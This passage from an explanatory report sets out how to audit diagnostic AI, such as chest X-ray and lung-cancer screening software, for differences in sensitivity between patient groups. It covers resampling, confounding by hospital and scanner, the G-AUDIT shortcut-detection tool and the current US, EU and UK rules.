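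False alarm rates are much easier to measure than miss rates, because most people screened are healthy. The programme's false alarm rate of 5% among poorer people has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. An audit is therefore likely to find significant differences in false alarms well before it finds them in misses, even if the misses matter more.

A good overall figure is no substitute for these numbers. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have, given the overall sensitivity and the group's share x of the patients:

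lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

The formula assumes that every miss falls in that group. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the people with the disease. For Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely tested chest X-ray product, average sensitivity across studies was 84% and women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. In the invented programme, poorer people have a fifth of the cancers and overall sensitivity is 86%. An auditor who knew only those two figures could not rule out a sensitivity of 30% for poorer people.

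### Gaps that arise by chance

Fairness studies often report the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups. Even if a system is equally sensitive for every group, this gap will almost always be above zero, because measured sensitivity varies by chance. The gap also tends to grow with the number of groups compared. If the true sensitivity were 80% in every group and each group had 100 cancers, the average gap would be about 4.5 percentage points with two groups, 8 with four and 11 with eight.

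An auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap chance would produce. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this for their chest X-ray models by resampling patients. Applied to sensitivity, the method works as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set until the sample is as large as the original. The same patient can come up more than once, and each brings all of his or her images.
2. Calculate each group's sensitivity in the sample and subtract that group's sensitivity in the full test set. Only the effect of chance remains.
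3. Record the difference between the highest and lowest of these values.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the chance gap is at least as large as the real one.

In Boston, the AUROC gap between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060 for the typical model, not much more than the 0.046 expected by chance. The gap in false alarm rates was 11.8 points, well above the 3.8 expected by chance.

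Sampling whole patients, instead of counting each image separately, keeps repeated X-rays of one person from counting as separate evidence. This made the gap expected by chance 1.4 times as large for sensitivity and 2.1 times as large for false alarm rates.

Testing many groups separately creates a similar problem. If no real gaps exist, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for the number of models they tested, and an auditor should do the same for the number of groups.

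### Looking for another explanation

A gap in sensitivity between patient groups can come from a difference between hospitals. Suppose a system finds 90% of cancers on the scanner at hospital A and 70% on the older scanner at hospital B. If 80% of better-off patients with cancer go to A and 80% of poorer ones go to B, the combined results will show a sensitivity of 86% for better-off patients and 74% for poorer ones, even though sensitivity is the same for both groups within each hospital.

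Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they combined patients from all their hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none did. But differences in false alarm rates were significant in 114 models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, and in 88 when they also matched the age band and the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

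Each extra factor held fixed splits the patients into smaller sets, so a real gap can go undetected because too few patients remain. A typical racial difference in AUROC had to reach 0.066 to be statistically significant when only hospital was held fixed, and 0.143 when all three factors were.

The gap still matters once its cause is known, because poorer patients in the two-hospital example still have more missed cancers. The hospital should replace the scanner or adjust the threshold for it, since retraining the model to ignore income would not close the gap. To account for stage of disease, the auditor should compare early tumours in one group with early tumours in the other.

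Comparing products can also narrow down the cause of a bias. Gaur and colleagues chose two models trained on data from the same trial, reasoning that a bias in both would suggest a problem with the data, while a bias in only one would suggest a problem with how its developers had trained it.

### Checking the data before training

Some problems are visible in the data before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built to look for them. G-AUDIT handles images, text and tables, while an earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), worked only on images.

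The tool searches for shortcuts, features that predict the diagnosis in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If many skin images come from a cancer clinic, where staff often photograph tumours beside a ruler, a model can learn that rulers indicate cancer. It will then make mistakes on smartphone photographs without a ruler.

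G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis, given the attribute)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the tool adjusts the result for chance. Detectability measures how well a neural network can identify the attribute from the image alone. A model can exploit an attribute only if both scores are above zero, because it must both recognise the attribute and benefit from it. The table gives some of the scores for a public collection of 25,331 skin images.

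| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes with the highest combined scores describe the image rather than the patient. Image height and width are probably proxies for the camera or clinic, and the network could still detect the original dimensions after the researchers resized every image to the same size. In medical notes checked for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. An audit limited to race, sex and age would have missed these risks.

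To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to the skin images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the real attributes were, and trained a model on them. They then reversed the link in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2, which is roughly the worst case for a shortcut of that strength.

An attribute can score high because it is a real risk factor, as age is for many diseases, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes a model may reasonably use. A model can also be less sensitive for one group even when the attribute scores low. Skin colour had a utility of zero, but a model could still miss more melanomas on dark skin because its training data included few of them. G-AUDIT can help explain or prevent a sensitivity gap, but measuring one requires a test on patients.

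### Deciding, and checking again

An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that sensitivity is equal. It may simply have been too small. A better rule is to name the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 5 points, and compare the whole confidence interval with it:

- If the whole interval lies within 5 points, the system passes.
- If the whole interval lies beyond 5 points, it fails.
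- If the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, the audit is undecided and needs more cases.

The invented programme fails because its gap is at least 9 points. The result for Venkadesh21 at its lower threshold is inconclusive. Its gap was 8 points, but the interval runs from about 6 points in favour of Black participants to 22 points against them, even assuming every scan came from a different person. To pass, even if measured sensitivity were exactly 90% in both groups, each group would need about 277 cancers for the interval to fit within 5 points either way.

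Many audits will be inconclusive, so the hospital or regulator should decide beforehand how to handle them. Rejecting every product with an inconclusive audit would keep useful software from patients, but approving them all would encourage manufacturers to run small tests. A reasonable compromise is to approve the product for a limited time, publish the uncertainty and require the manufacturer to collect the missing cases. The auditor should also check that each group's sensitivity is high enough and its false alarm rate tolerable.

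A system that passes the check may later fail it, because a new scanner, a software update or a change in who attends can shift one group's scores. If the invented programme screened a similar set of new people every year, it would take about three years to collect 246 cancers among poorer people. In the meantime, it can track each group's flagging rate and average score every month. These figures do not measure sensitivity, but if the share of poorer people flagged fell suddenly after a scanner change, that would be a reason to investigate at once.

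### How many products have had such a check?

Few commercial products have published results that would allow even a basic comparison between patient groups. In November 2024, Walston and colleagues searched for studies that tested radiology AI products on patients from outside the development data, and found 545 studies of 252 products. Researchers described the mix of patients by sex, age or race in 392 of the studies. In only 77 of the 545 (14%), covering 52 products, did they give both the number of patients in each group and the system's results for them.

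Race was reported least often. Only eight studies gave both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity. Lung studies did slightly better than average, as 30 of 139 gave some results by group. Newer studies and manufacturer-funded studies were not significantly more likely to include such results.

Studies that report results by group are often too small to compare those groups. Among 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software, 14 probably had too few patients to compare even men with women, the two largest patient groups. One study had 1,232 patients in total but needed 1,399 of each sex, according to the researchers' formula.

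The review did not cover income or insurance, so it does not show how many products have published results for poorer patients. A single author did the searching and selection, which could have introduced errors, but these are unlikely to have changed the overall finding.

Official documents do not provide the missing results for each patient group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products had results by scanner manufacturer, and one program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices authorised in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

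### What do the rules require?

The main American, European and British rules require evidence, disclosure or reasonable efforts to avoid discrimination, but none requires a diagnostic system to be equally sensitive in every patient group.

The FDA comes closest to asking for the right comparison. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025) advises manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device provides similar benefits to all relevant demographic groups (for example, by race, ethnicity, sex and age). But FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and in July 2026 the agency's website still marked this document as a draft that was not for implementation. An FDA list of planned guidance puts the final version in the lower of two priority categories. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that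 AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In August 2026 the FDA also asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

American hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The US health department's 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

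The rule goes further than disclosure, but it has two weaknesses as a check on sensitivity. First, income is not on the list, so a system that missed more cancers in poorer people would not break the rule for that reason alone. Second, the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. A network that receives only a scan may fall outside that duty, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. A system with a separate threshold for each racial group would clearly fall within that duty, even if its purpose was to equalise sensitivity.

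Roller and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

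The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, with transition periods for older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028. It requires manufacturers to show that a device works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and to keep monitoring it after sale. Walston and colleagues point out that neither a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, nor FDA authorisation means that a product is free of bias against particular groups.

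In 2021, Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for machine learning with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, test data should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. A fair test needs representative data, but a group that makes up 3% of patients will also make up about 3% of a representative sample. That is usually too few patients to measure the model's sensitivity for that group, so an auditor needs extra cases from small groups.

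A legal requirement for equal sensitivity would be hard to enforce now because most manufacturers have not published the data needed to judge it. Regulators could start by requiring manufacturers to report, for each group, the number of people with the disease and the sensitivity and false alarm rate at the recommended threshold, and to explain how they looked for missed cases. Hospitals can already ask for the same information before they buy.
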